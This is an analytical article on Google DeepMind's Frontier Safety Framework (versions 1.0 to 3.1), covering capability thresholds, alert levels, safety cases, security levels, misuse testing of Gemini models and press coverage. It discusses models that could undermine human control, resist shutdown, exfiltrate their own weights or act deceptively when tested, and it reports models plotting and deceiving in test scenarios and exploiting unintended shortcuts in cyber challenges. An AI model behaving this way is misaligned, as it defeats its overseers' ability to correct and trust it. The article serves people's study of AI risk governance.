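# Google's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework: its scenarios of AI beyond human control

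## What Google published in September 2025, and what the headlines said

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's set of rules for finding and reducing severe risks from its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the first version in May 2024 and has revised it three times since. The press took notice of version 3.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which appeared on 22 September 2025. Several outlets presented it as a report on AI beyond human control.

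Google's 16-page Frontier Safety Framework sets out what the company will test its own models for, and what it will do when a model comes near a dangerous level of ability. The document contains no experiments or test results, and Google does not claim in it that any model has escaped human control. Results for particular models appear in separate reports, including Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

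Google groups the risks into three categories. Misuse is harm by a person who uses a model for purposes its developer does not want, such as building weapons, attacking computer networks or manipulating people on a large scale. Machine learning research and development (ML R&D) covers models so useful for building better AI that society could lose some of its ability to manage the risks. Misalignment covers models that may pursue aims their developer did not intend and may then be hard for people to control. For each category, Google defines critical capability levels, at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

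The headlines were about misalignment, which takes up one of the framework's sixteen pages. Google labels that page exploratory and "illustrative only". For misuse and ML R&D, Google recommends how tightly a developer should guard a model that reaches a threshold and states when the remaining risk would be acceptable, but it does neither for misalignment.

### The vocabulary

Google DeepMind's website describes a frontier model as one of the company's most powerful general-purpose models. The glossary in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the term more exactly, as a model whose general abilities to reason and to act as an agent (to carry out tasks over many steps, often with software tools) "near or exceed those of other Google models". Successive versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run, but Google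 commits to checking whether a new version needs fresh testing.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Developers have to protect them because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without permission. Google calls the theft of weights exfiltration. It warns that a thief could remove the safeguards that developers trained into the model or built around it, and so gain access to any dangerous abilities those safeguards were holding back. Most of the protection is ordinary computer security against outsiders and dishonest staff, but in the pages on ML R&D, Google adds in a single sentence that the same measures protect against a model exfiltrating itself.

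External deployment is release to anyone outside Google, from a few trusted testers to the general public, while internal deployment is use by Google's own employees. For misuse, Google requires a review only before external release, because an outside criminal can do little with a model that only employees can reach. Reviewers assess a safety case, which is a written argument that the model's risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. A model that speeds up AI research could do damage inside the company before any customer has seen it, so version 3.0 requires the same review before large-scale internal use of models at the ML R&D thresholds.

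### Where the risks come from

Misuse and misalignment differ in who intends the harm. Google DeepMind researchers had made this distinction five months earlier in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a 145-page paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work. Axios, in *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), described the paper as a plea for long-term safety planning while much of the industry, and the Trump administration, concentrated on beating China. The paper traces severe harm to four sources.

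- **Misuse.** The user is the adversary. A hacker, for instance, gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment.** The AI is the adversary, in the sense that it knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. The paper's example is a model whose confident answers stand up to human checking although the model knows they are wrong.
- **Mistakes.** Nobody intends harm. An AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.
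- **Structural risks.** The harm comes out of the dealings of many people, organisations and AI systems with one another, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very loosely, to include a model with an instinctive bias from its training and a model that training has led to sincerely believe some harmful action is good. A model can therefore be misaligned in this sense without hiding anything. The four sources also overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, which would be both misuse and misalignment.

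The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It says that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should make severe harm from mistakes much less likely, and that structural risks call for norms and institutions that no single developer can supply. It presents the framework as a way to address misuse, in which Google tests whether a model has a dangerous ability and adds safeguards if it does. For misalignment, it relies mainly on research into better oversight and training, with monitoring and access controls in case those fail.

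ML R&D is not one of the four sources because it is an ability, and a model that has it could make several of those sources worse. Google DeepMind says in version 3.1 that such a model may heighten misuse, misalignment and structural risks.

The paper also helps explain why a company would write rules for events that have not happened. For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend releasing a technology in stages, watching for harm and correcting it. They think this fails for severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They leave the exact boundary to society, but a self-driving car crash falls below it and human extinction well above. They cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation beforehand. This approach requires developers to prepare on limited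 evidence, and some of the work may prove unnecessary. So a scenario's presence in the framework is, at best, weak evidence that Google expects it to happen.

### Four versions in two years

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is dated 17 May 2024. That month, sixteen companies agreed at an AI summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

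When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first version of the framework, it described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models". That version covered autonomy, biological weapons, cyber attacks and ML R&D. The autonomy threshold, which comes closest to the later headlines, describes a model that can acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind framed even this danger as misuse by people. It mentioned protection against AI systems that act against humans only in a list of possible future work.

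Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 4 February 2025, dropped the autonomy threshold and added a section on "deceptive alignment", defined as the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control over AI systems". Google declined to say how likely this was. The section set two thresholds based on whether a model can use reasoning to get around human oversight.

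Version 3.0 followed in September. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation, moved ML R&D from the misuse family into its own, and replaced the heading "deceptive alignment" with the broader "misalignment". In version 1.0, Google had said it would put deployment or development on hold, or add further testing, if a model became dangerous before safeguards were ready. In version 2.0, it wrote that its response "may involve" a hold. Version 3.0 has no such sentence, though Google still requires adequate security for the weights before further development once a model reaches a misuse or ML R&D threshold. Google also made the framework less conditional by removing version 2.0's warning that its own adherence might depend on whether other companies adopted similar rules.

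The current version is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. It was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The 20-page document adds a lower tier of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google also merged misalignment with ML R&D and dropped the "exploratory" label. The first of the two thresholds from February 2025 is kept almost word for word, but it is now in the lower tier.

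### From "undermine human control" to "resisting shutdown"

Version 3.0 says that a misaligned model may have the potential to "undermine human control". Google does not spell out what that would look like in practice. The words "shutdown" and "shut down" do not appear in the 16 pages.

They come from the announcement. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), posted on Google DeepMind's website the day the framework was published, describes "potential future scenarios" in which misaligned models might interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations". This seems a fair gloss, because switching a system off is about the most basic control people have over it, and a model that seriously undermined human control would presumably interfere with that too. But no threshold in the framework depends on whether a model resists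 shutdown.

In the same post, Flynn and colleagues also describe the thresholds carried over from version 2.0 as the point at which a model "starts to think deceptively". This description is harder to defend, because the thresholds concern what a model is able to do. A model reaches the first one when it could get around basic oversight well enough that Google can no longer rule out a serious loss of control, even if the model has never deceived anyone.

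Press coverage drew largely on the announcement's language. On the same day, Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* that Google had updated the framework for "new threats", including the risk that a model might try to stop people from shutting it down or modifying it. ZDNET and Ars Technica also led with AI beyond human control and resistance to shutdown. SiliconANGLE stayed closer to the source in *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation and shutdown* (2025), reporting that safety reviews now cover "scenarios where models may resist human shutdown or control". ZME Science strayed furthest from the text in *Google DeepMind is now warning that AI models could resist shutdown*, which reported that the framework had introduced a category called "shutdown resistance", though the framework has no such category.

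The word "new" is also misleading. The two misalignment thresholds in version 3.0 repeat those of February 2025 almost word for word, so the part of the framework that best fits the headlines was seven months old. If anything, Google had become more tentative about it. In February it called automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning "an effective mitigation" for models at the first threshold, and in September it called this "one possible mitigation". Google did extend the framework's treatment of misalignment in the rules for ML R&D, but this drew fewer headlines. There, Flynn and colleagues warn that a capable model might act without direction, and that developers are likely to build such models into the process of making and releasing AI.

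Axios also described critical capability levels as Google's label for emerging threats, when they are levels of ability. Calling them threats makes the list read like a report of things that are already happening rather than a set of abilities to test for. Axios did report some actual behaviour, noting that recent models had plotted and used deception in test scenarios, but that evidence came from outside the framework.

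Google has since used wording closer to that of the headlines. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, which assesses the model against both tiers of thresholds, has a chapter titled "Loss of Control".

Version 3.0 treats manipulation as misuse by people, whereas the coverage also claimed that a model might manipulate the people who oversee it. In the pages on ML R&D, Google's stated concern is whether society can adapt to powerful models and govern them, whereas the coverage claimed that AI might produce systems that people can no longer understand.

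## Critical capability levels: how a scenario becomes a threshold

Nobody can test directly for a scenario such as a criminal using a model to black out a city, so Google turns each scenario into a claim about what a model can do. This claim is called a critical capability level (CCL). To set one, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

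A CCL describes a model "absent mitigation measures", meaning with its safeguards off. Safeguards can make a model at a CCL acceptable to release, but they never move it back below the CCL. Reaching a CCL does not necessarily lead to harm. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it had chosen the levels conservatively and that it was "not clear to what extent" they would translate into harm in the real world.

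### From a path to a decision

Google has described the search for paths most fully for cyber attacks. For its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, state espionage and computer worms. Its researchers split each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target to the final theft or damage. They worked with one or two experts per case to estimate how much each phase cost the attackers and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Under this method, an AI ability matters if it would greatly reduce the cost of an expensive phase.

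Google did not attempt such estimates for ML R&D because it considered the scenarios too abstract and too new, with no historical data to work from. It set those thresholds by overall judgement instead. The CCLs are therefore based on quite different amounts of evidence, although they are presented in the same way.

Google then tests models for these abilities in what it calls early warning evaluations. Testers give the model scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan, run code and use other tools, because outsiders will probably do the same. Google runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement. Version 3.1 lets Google DeepMind skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers would accept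 the remaining risk even from a model that had reached a threshold.

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, so that a model will reach that threshold before a later model can reach the CCL between assessments. For ML R&D, the alert threshold may depend on how much Google's models are speeding up the company's own research rather than on test scores.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyber by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older test, but Google judged that it had not reached the CCL because it solved none of the 13 in a newer, more realistic one. Successive models can stay between the alert threshold and the CCL for a long time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to enter this range, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro was still in it, according to its model card as quoted by ConductAtlas.

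Version 3.1 adds that if a model reaches an alert threshold but remains far from the CCL, Google may change the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has become too easy. But it also lets Google change the threshold just after a model has crossed it, so outsiders would need to see the reason each time.

A model that reaches a CCL needs safeguards. Security mitigations protect the weights from theft. Deployment mitigations make the model harder to misuse after release, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests, watching for suspicious use, checking who users are and closing accounts.

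Google's staff then write a safety case. Engineers have long written such documents for nuclear plants and railways, usually to persuade a regulator. For a misuse CCL, the case might argue that the model nearly always refuses dangerous requests, that skilled testers seldom get round the refusals, that monitoring would catch most people who did, and that the model therefore adds acceptably little to the likelihood of severe harm. The talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes a safety case for AI systems already in use. The team listed nine pathways to harm and wrote a couple of pages on each to argue that its risk was low.

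*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper by safety assurance experts, finds "significant limitations" in how alignment researchers have borrowed the method from their field. One difference at Google is that the company both writes the case and judges it. The framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming one, but according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions for that model.

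### An invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a test runs from 0 to 100 and experts agree that a true ability of 80 corresponds to the CCL. The previous model scored 40 and the present one scores 52, a gain of 12 points between assessments. Suppose also that a score can understate a model's ability by up to 5 points, because testers do not always elicit its full ability.

In the worst case, a model scores just under the alert threshold, is really 5 points better than its score, and has a successor that gains another 12 points before anyone tests again. To catch this in time, the alert threshold can be no higher than:

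CCL − gain between assessments − test error = 80 − 12 − 5 = 63

If the gains continue at the same pace, the next few assessments come out as follows.

| Score | Highest plausible ability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 57 | Below the alert threshold |
| 64 | 69 | Alert threshold crossed, CCL not reached |
| 76 | 81 | Cannot rule out that the model is at the CCL |
| 88 | 93 | CCL reached |

Had Google put the alert threshold at 77, the model scoring 76 would not have triggered an alert, although it might already have been past the CCL. Faster progress could also take a model past the CCL without an alert. If gains doubled to 24 points, the alert threshold would have to drop to 51, and the present model would already be over it. Testing twice as often would return the gain per interval to 12 and the threshold to 63. Google lists both more frequent tests and a different alert threshold as remedies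 for when progress uses up its safety buffer.

The real calculation is much less exact, because Google does not publish a figure for the expected gain or for the error, and no single score marks a CCL. Past gains are also a poor guide if a new training method produces a sudden jump.

### The "cannot rule out" verdict

Google's practice has a counterpart to the third row of the table. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google says it allows a safety margin when judging whether a model has reached a CCL, to account for uncertainty, including the limits of its tests and of its analysis of possible threats. It does not say how large the margin is. If the evidence does not rule out that a model has reached a CCL, Google labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards accordingly.

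Google had already done roughly this with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. The model crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and Google needed more study to decide whether the model had also reached the CCL. Google released it anyway, with extra safeguards and an internal safety case, and by November had concluded that it was below the CCL. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it released Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company's finding that "clearly ruling out" the relevant risks was "not possible".

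This seems to me the right default... 

because a developer that waits for proof of danger may get it too late. It does depend on a developer being willing to admit doubt, since weak tests can rarely rule anything out and somebody has to decide when the remaining doubt is small enough.

Outsiders have trouble checking that decision. Google withheld the details of its CBRN threat models for Deep Think to prevent misuse. Between August and November it also published version 3.0, which redefined the CBRN threshold in terms of expected harm. Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro fell below an alert threshold that the older Deep Think had crossed. Google says the updated framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be true, but readers cannot tell how much of the change came from the model rather than the new definition.

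The definition of the first misalignment threshold includes the phrase "cannot rule out", so in theory poor evidence should make a model more likely to count as having reached it.

### The argument for releasing a model below every threshold

Google's procedure depends on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A model can contribute substantially to severe harm only if it has certain abilities.
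2. Google can foresee the main paths to severe harm, and so knows which abilities to look for.
3. Tests reveal those abilities in time.
4. So a model below every CCL poses an acceptable level of severe risk.

Severe harm seems, almost by definition, to require certain abilities, but they need not all be in one model. An attacker could combine several models with ordinary software and human skill, and need Google's model for only one step. Partly for this reason, Google tests models with scaffolding, so that it assesses the kind of system people are likely to build. It also expects any acceleration of AI research to come more from "systems of models integrated with workflows" than from a single model. But testing Google's models with Google's scaffolding is weak evidence of what one of them could add to a system that includes a rival's models.

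Another criticism is that test scores may overstate the danger. Google calls this an open question for CBRN weapons, because laboratory work takes practical skill that a written answer may not supply. This does not weaken the argument for release, which assumes only that the abilities are necessary for severe harm, not that they are sufficient. If the criticism is right, Google's thresholds are too cautious.

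Foreseeing the paths to harm is harder. A path nobody has thought of has no CCL, test or alert threshold, so a model that could cause harm that way will pass every assessment. Google added harmful manipulation to its list only in September 2025. Even for CBRN weapons, which experts have studied for decades, Google calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain".

Google replies that it keeps looking for new kinds of risk, reviews the framework at least once a year and learns from monitoring after release. But for severe harm, learning after release may be too late, as Google DeepMind's safety researchers argued in April 2025.

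The tests can fail in several ways. Google admits that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google does when assessing the risk, so it says its tests must be conservative. It makes an exception for ML R&D because it does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research. A test can also measure the wrong thing, a worry Ho and Berg raise about biological weapons. Finally, a model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

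The only fixed time for a full assessment is the model's first external release. By then, employees may have used the model for a while, and a model that works against its overseers could already have acted against them. Google says it conducts parts of its assessment throughout development, and it may run tests after any large round of training. It also brings in outside testers. The alert threshold and the safety margin help with uncertainty that Google knows about, but they help much less if a test misses an ability altogether.

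Even if the tests work, calling the remaining risk acceptable takes a further judgement. Google reasons that a model below every CCL "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm, but such a model could still do a good deal of lesser harm. Google says that it also applies safeguards to models below the CCLs, and it leaves other risks to its wider AI Principles. In April 2026 it added thresholds for lesser harm to the framework, which suggests that it had come to see this gap as worth closing.

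### The acceptance rules

A model that reaches a CCL can still be acceptable. For misuse, Google requires deployment mitigations that reduce the risk to an acceptable level before external release. It also requires security that meets the recommended level or that it otherwise judges adequate.

Version 3.0 introduces these conditions with "if, for example", so, strictly, they are only examples of what Google would accept. Version 3.1 drops "for example" but keeps the alternative route for security. Under both versions, Google may release a model's weights openly if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

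#### Comparison with rivals

When Google judges its safeguards against misuse, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a rival's model has reached the same CCL and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model is "less likely to materially increase risk". The deployment rules in version 2.0 did not mention this comparison.

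The idea behind it is sensible. Strict safeguards add little safety when a criminal can already get the same help elsewhere, but they still burden honest users, for example when a model refuses a legitimate question about virology.

But if every developer reasons this way, two companies might both relax their safeguards, each because of what the other has released, and both would be following the rule. The comparison can also become outdated. If a rival fixes its safeguards next week, Google's model would be the easier one to misuse. And Google has to judge from outside how capable and how well protected the rival's model is. The reasoning is most convincing when the rival has published its weights, because nobody can recall those, and much weaker when the model runs only on its developer's servers.

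Google applies the same comparison to security, and the wording has become looser. Under version 2.0, Google could lower the recommended security level if its model was no more capable than widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Under version 3.0, the other models need only have weaker security, and Google no longer needs some sign that they are safe in practice.

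For ML R&D, Google's listed factors include rivals for security but not for deployment. Leaving them out for deployment makes sense, since another company's carelessness doesn't make a model that sabotages Google's research any less dangerous.

#### Misalignment without a rule

The misalignment thresholds in version 3.0 have no acceptance rule, so Google could find that a model had reached one of them, release it without further safeguards and still comply with the framework. The only safeguard the framework describes for them is automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning, which Google "may" apply.

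The misalignment tests were new, and a firm rule based on poor tests could have given false assurance or blocked harmless models. Google also regarded the ML R&D thresholds, which do have acceptance rules, as the more mature way to manage misalignment. But immaturity alone does not explain why misalignment had no such rule, because Google wrote one for harmful manipulation, which it also called exploratory.

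Under Version 3.1, when a model reaches the threshold for stealth and situational awareness, Google must either reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level or judge that the model is "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. It must also judge the security adequate. The second option could spare a well-behaved model needless restrictions, but it relies on Google's judgment of how the model tends to behave at a point when the model may be able to get around basic oversight.

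#### Safeguards that depend on the whole industry

Google writes that some safeguards protect society only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This is easy to defend for the security of model weights, because if five companies have equally dangerous models and four guard their weights well, a thief will go to the fifth. Google is also candid about the limits of what one company can do.

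The claim is too strong if it covers every safeguard. A thief has fewer targets when four models are well guarded than when none are, and a company that watches its own AI agents for sabotage benefits whether or not its rivals do the same. Combined with the comparison clause, the claim gives every company a reason to wait for the others. In version 3.0, at least, the claim is an argument for common rules and no longer an explicit condition of Google's own adherence.

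### Security levels

Google takes its security levels from RAND, an American research organisation, which ranks attackers in five classes and sets a level of security that should stop each. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals who make a moderate effort, and level 3 crime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop all but the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers, and level 5 should stop those too. Google adopts the goals of each level but does not commit to the specific measures that RAND lists.

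| Threshold | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Cyber attacks | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| AI research substantially accelerated | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| AI research teams fully automated | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Misalignment | None | No fixed level; Google judges what is adequate |

Level 2+ is Google's own addition. It adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to level 2. This protection may include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams, mock attacks by skilled intruders and a 24-hour response team.

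Google's reasons for stopping there differ by risk. For CBRN weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help have few resources and are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. But a syndicate could steal the weights and sell them to these people or leak them, a risk that Level 2+ partly addresses. For cyber attacks, Google grants that well-resourced states might want such a model, so it has knowingly set a security level that a determined state could probably defeat. It thinks that AI will also improve defence and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

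The Frontier Safety Framework recommends far more protection for a model that can fully automate AI research, because anyone who stole it might quickly build a much more powerful one. The framework accepts "substantial innovation costs" for this protection, but adds that the whole field must adopt security level 4 together.

### Tracked capability levels

Flynn and colleagues wrote in announcing version 3.0 that Google had sharpened its CCLs to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. This left less serious harms without thresholds. Version 3.1 partly fills this gap with two tracked capability levels (TCLs) for significant but not severe harm, one for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness.

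TCLs and alert thresholds both lie below a CCL. Crossing an alert threshold means a model may soon reach a CCL, and leads to closer study. A TCL marks a danger in its own right. A model that reaches one needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and Google must find that risk acceptable before releasing the model externally. For stealth and situational awareness, the same applies before high-risk internal use, such as letting the model build security systems. Google requires a full safety case only at a CCL.

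A member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, welcomed the new tier in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* as a way to manage risks before they become severe, but noted that Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. This gap is serious because the two CBRN thresholds differ in little else, so two careful assessors could disagree about which one a model has reached. The reviewer also calls the stealth threshold "notably vague" and asks which tests would decide whether a model has reached it, who inside Google can block a release, and when outside experts must be involved.

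### The missing model card

The launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 tested whether Google would keep promises of this kind. Google called it its most capable model yet, but released it without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. There was still no card on 9 April, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

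Google had made the relevant promises outside the framework. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports, including the results of tests for dangerous abilities, on all major new models more powerful than the existing best. It accepted similar duties under a G7 code of conduct that October and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that the release broke the Seoul promises outright. Nolan and Kahn wrote more cautiously of an "apparent violation".

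Google answered that it had tested the model before release, including with evaluators outside the development team, and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not tell Fortune whether British or American government testers had examined the model. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that companies unable to keep even their most basic transparency promises were releasing models too quickly. OpenAI had also published its report on Deep Research weeks after releasing the product.

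Google did publish a card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, but it came weeks after the launch, too late to be of much use to anyone who might have questioned the launch. The delay does not show that Google skipped its tests, but until the card appeared, the public had only Google's word that it had run them.

Following the framework exactly would not have solved the problem. Even version 3.0 does not promise a public report on each model. It says only that Google "aims" to inform governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Google has since gone further than the framework requires by publishing separate safety reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Google model to cross the alert threshold for serious help with cyber attacks, though the version released in March may not have crossed it.

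## Misuse: help with weapons and cyber attacks

Gemini models have crossed an alert threshold for both weapons and cyber attacks. The table gives the verdicts on three models, taken from Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, its report on Gemini 3 Pro and a more recent model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026).

| Model | Date | CBRN weapons | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert threshold crossed; CCL undecided, later ruled out | Alert threshold crossed; CCL not reached |
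| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Alert threshold not crossed | Alert threshold crossed; CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Alert threshold crossed; neither TCL nor CCL reached | Alert threshold crossed; CCL not reached |

The conclusion about cyber attacks stayed the same for a year, but the one about weapons changed twice. Google also changed the weapons threshold between the first two models.

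### What the two thresholds mean

A model reaches the weapons CCL if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" in attack scenarios that Google has worked out in advance. Expected harm is the severity of an attack weighted by its likelihood. The limit on resources keeps the focus on individuals and small groups, since a state weapons programme can hire its own scientists. The cyber CCL has no such limit and covers any attacker who gets enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on the same scale.

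Google measures this help, or uplift, against a baseline without generative AI. In its weapons tests, the baseline is what a person could find on the web. A fixed baseline lets Google catch a series of small gains that together cross the threshold, which it could miss if it compared each model only with the previous one. Because the baseline excludes generative AI, a Google model can reach the threshold even if a rival's model is equally helpful, although Google may consider rivals later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The baseline will probably get harder to apply as search engines answer more questions with AI-written text.

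A model reaches the lower threshold for weapons, the TCL, if its help to the same kinds of people creates a "material risk" of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind recommends no particular security level for this threshold and sets no TCL for cyber attacks. The lack of a cyber TCL is a little odd, because cyber attacks that do serious but limited damage, such as ransomware at a single hospital, are far more common than attacks with chemical or nuclear weapons. Google says it may add TCLs as its threat modelling develops.

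### Why both got security level 2+

In version 3.1, Google chose level 2+ for both risks, for nearly opposite reasons. A leaked weapons model could do great damage because some of these weapons are hard to defend against, but the people most likely to use it would have little ability to steal it. A cyber model might attract thieves as capable as states, but society could adapt after a leak.

The new level also reflects a wider range of threats. Version 3.0 addressed the theft of model weights, and version 3.1 adds unauthorised modification, because someone with access could remove a model's safeguards without taking a copy. Google's examples of suitable measures therefore include checking training data for signs of tampering and processing untrusted inputs in an isolated environment. Google is less worried about employees using a model for their own attacks. It judges that ordinary background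 checks and access limits deal with that risk, and requires nothing further for now.

### From past attacks to test questions

Google had much better material for modelling cyber attacks than for modelling weapons. It had experts estimate what the phases of past attacks cost, and it identified four skills that attackers need: scouting a target, building tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden during and after the operation. Google's main cyber test measures these skills, on the theory that automating them, even partly, makes sophisticated attacks cheaper.

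The cost estimates are rough because they came from only one or two experts per attack. A list of past attacks also leaves out attacks that nobody tried because they would have taken too much labour, and cheap AI labour might make those attacks attractive.

For weapons, Google built its scenarios from published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. The resulting estimates of harm are very uncertain. Google uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve the most attention, which requires less precision than predicting casualties. But the CCL itself depends on expected harm, so the judgement about whether a model has reached it is also uncertain.

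### Gemini 3 Pro and the cyber threshold

In November 2025, Google gave Gemini 3 Pro two sets of cyber challenges. The older set has 50, of which 12 are hard, and each tests a single difficult step, such as writing code to exploit a known weakness. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the hard ones. Google says the Gemini 2.5 models solved six, although the model card for Deep Think had listed only four for that model.

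A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each. This measure suits an attacker who can easily retry, though against a real target the early failures might alert the defenders. In two of the 11 challenges it solved, the model found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google's experts counted both because they thought the model could probably have solved the challenges properly and the shortcuts had made them only slightly easier. Gemini 3 Pro also had more tools than earlier models, including web search, and Google warns against a strict comparison with their results. Some of the jump from six to 11 may therefore come from the testing conditions.

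The newer set has 13 simulated end-to-end attacks, in which the model has to scout a network, break in, explore it and then break in further. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them.

Google reasonably placed the model below the CCL on this evidence, but the second test does not quite match the threshold. The CCL concerns how much a model helps an attacker, who may well be skilled enough to take over when the model gets stuck. A model could fail all 13 attacks and still make most of the phases take much less effort. The 11 solved challenges may be better evidence of this help, and they suggest more risk. Google got some reassurance from outside testers, who found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at certain well-defined tasks but still struggled with hard ones.

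Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. They are meant to stop the model from giving concrete help with an attack while still letting it explain textbook material, analyse publicly known weaknesses and answer general questions about attack methods if the answers are easy to find online. The results are more than a year old. Google has since confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests.

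### The weapons verdict on two models

A model reached the weapons CCL in force when Google tested Deep Think if it could give a "low-resourced actor" significant help with scientific procedures that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and if that help would substantially increase the actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

Google tested Deep Think with its new safeguards off. The model scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every external multiple-choice test Google reported, and it provided uplift in some stages of some of the paths to harm Google studied. Google at first left open whether the model had reached the CCL, and noted that a real attempt would also need restricted materials and specialised skills, and would be prone to failure. The extra safeguards at release included filters on dangerous answers, monitoring for serious misuse and the power to close abusive accounts.

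Three months later, Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0. Its experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage, trying to get more out of the model than an attacker could find on the web. In biology, chemistry and radiology, they found that the model mainly saved time. Its answers to nuclear questions were generally accurate and usable but contained little new information. In written tests, the model's answers were also mostly accurate but lacked the detail a poorly resourced attacker would need.

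Outside testers broadly agreed, finding that in chemistry and biology the model could save time for people with technical training but did little for people with less, and sometimes set them back. Another group rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Google decided that Gemini 3 Pro had not even reached the alert threshold, but kept safeguards in this area as well.

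### What happened in the laboratory

All of these tests measure what a model can write. Ho and Berg, who reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI developers, found that models soon reach top scores on the public tests and that it is unclear what this implies about real danger. Google makes a similar point about multiple-choice questions, which test knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. A low score is therefore reassuring, but a high score is hard to interpret.

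More direct evidence comes from a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, run by Panoplia Laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and helped to fund it. Some novices had help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a control group had only the internet. Google used preliminary results from the trial in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. It called them a useful signal but gave no figures.

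In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is probably the finished version of the Panoplia trial, since the design and dates fit, but Google names only the laboratory. If it is the same trial, the two reports are one piece of evidence.

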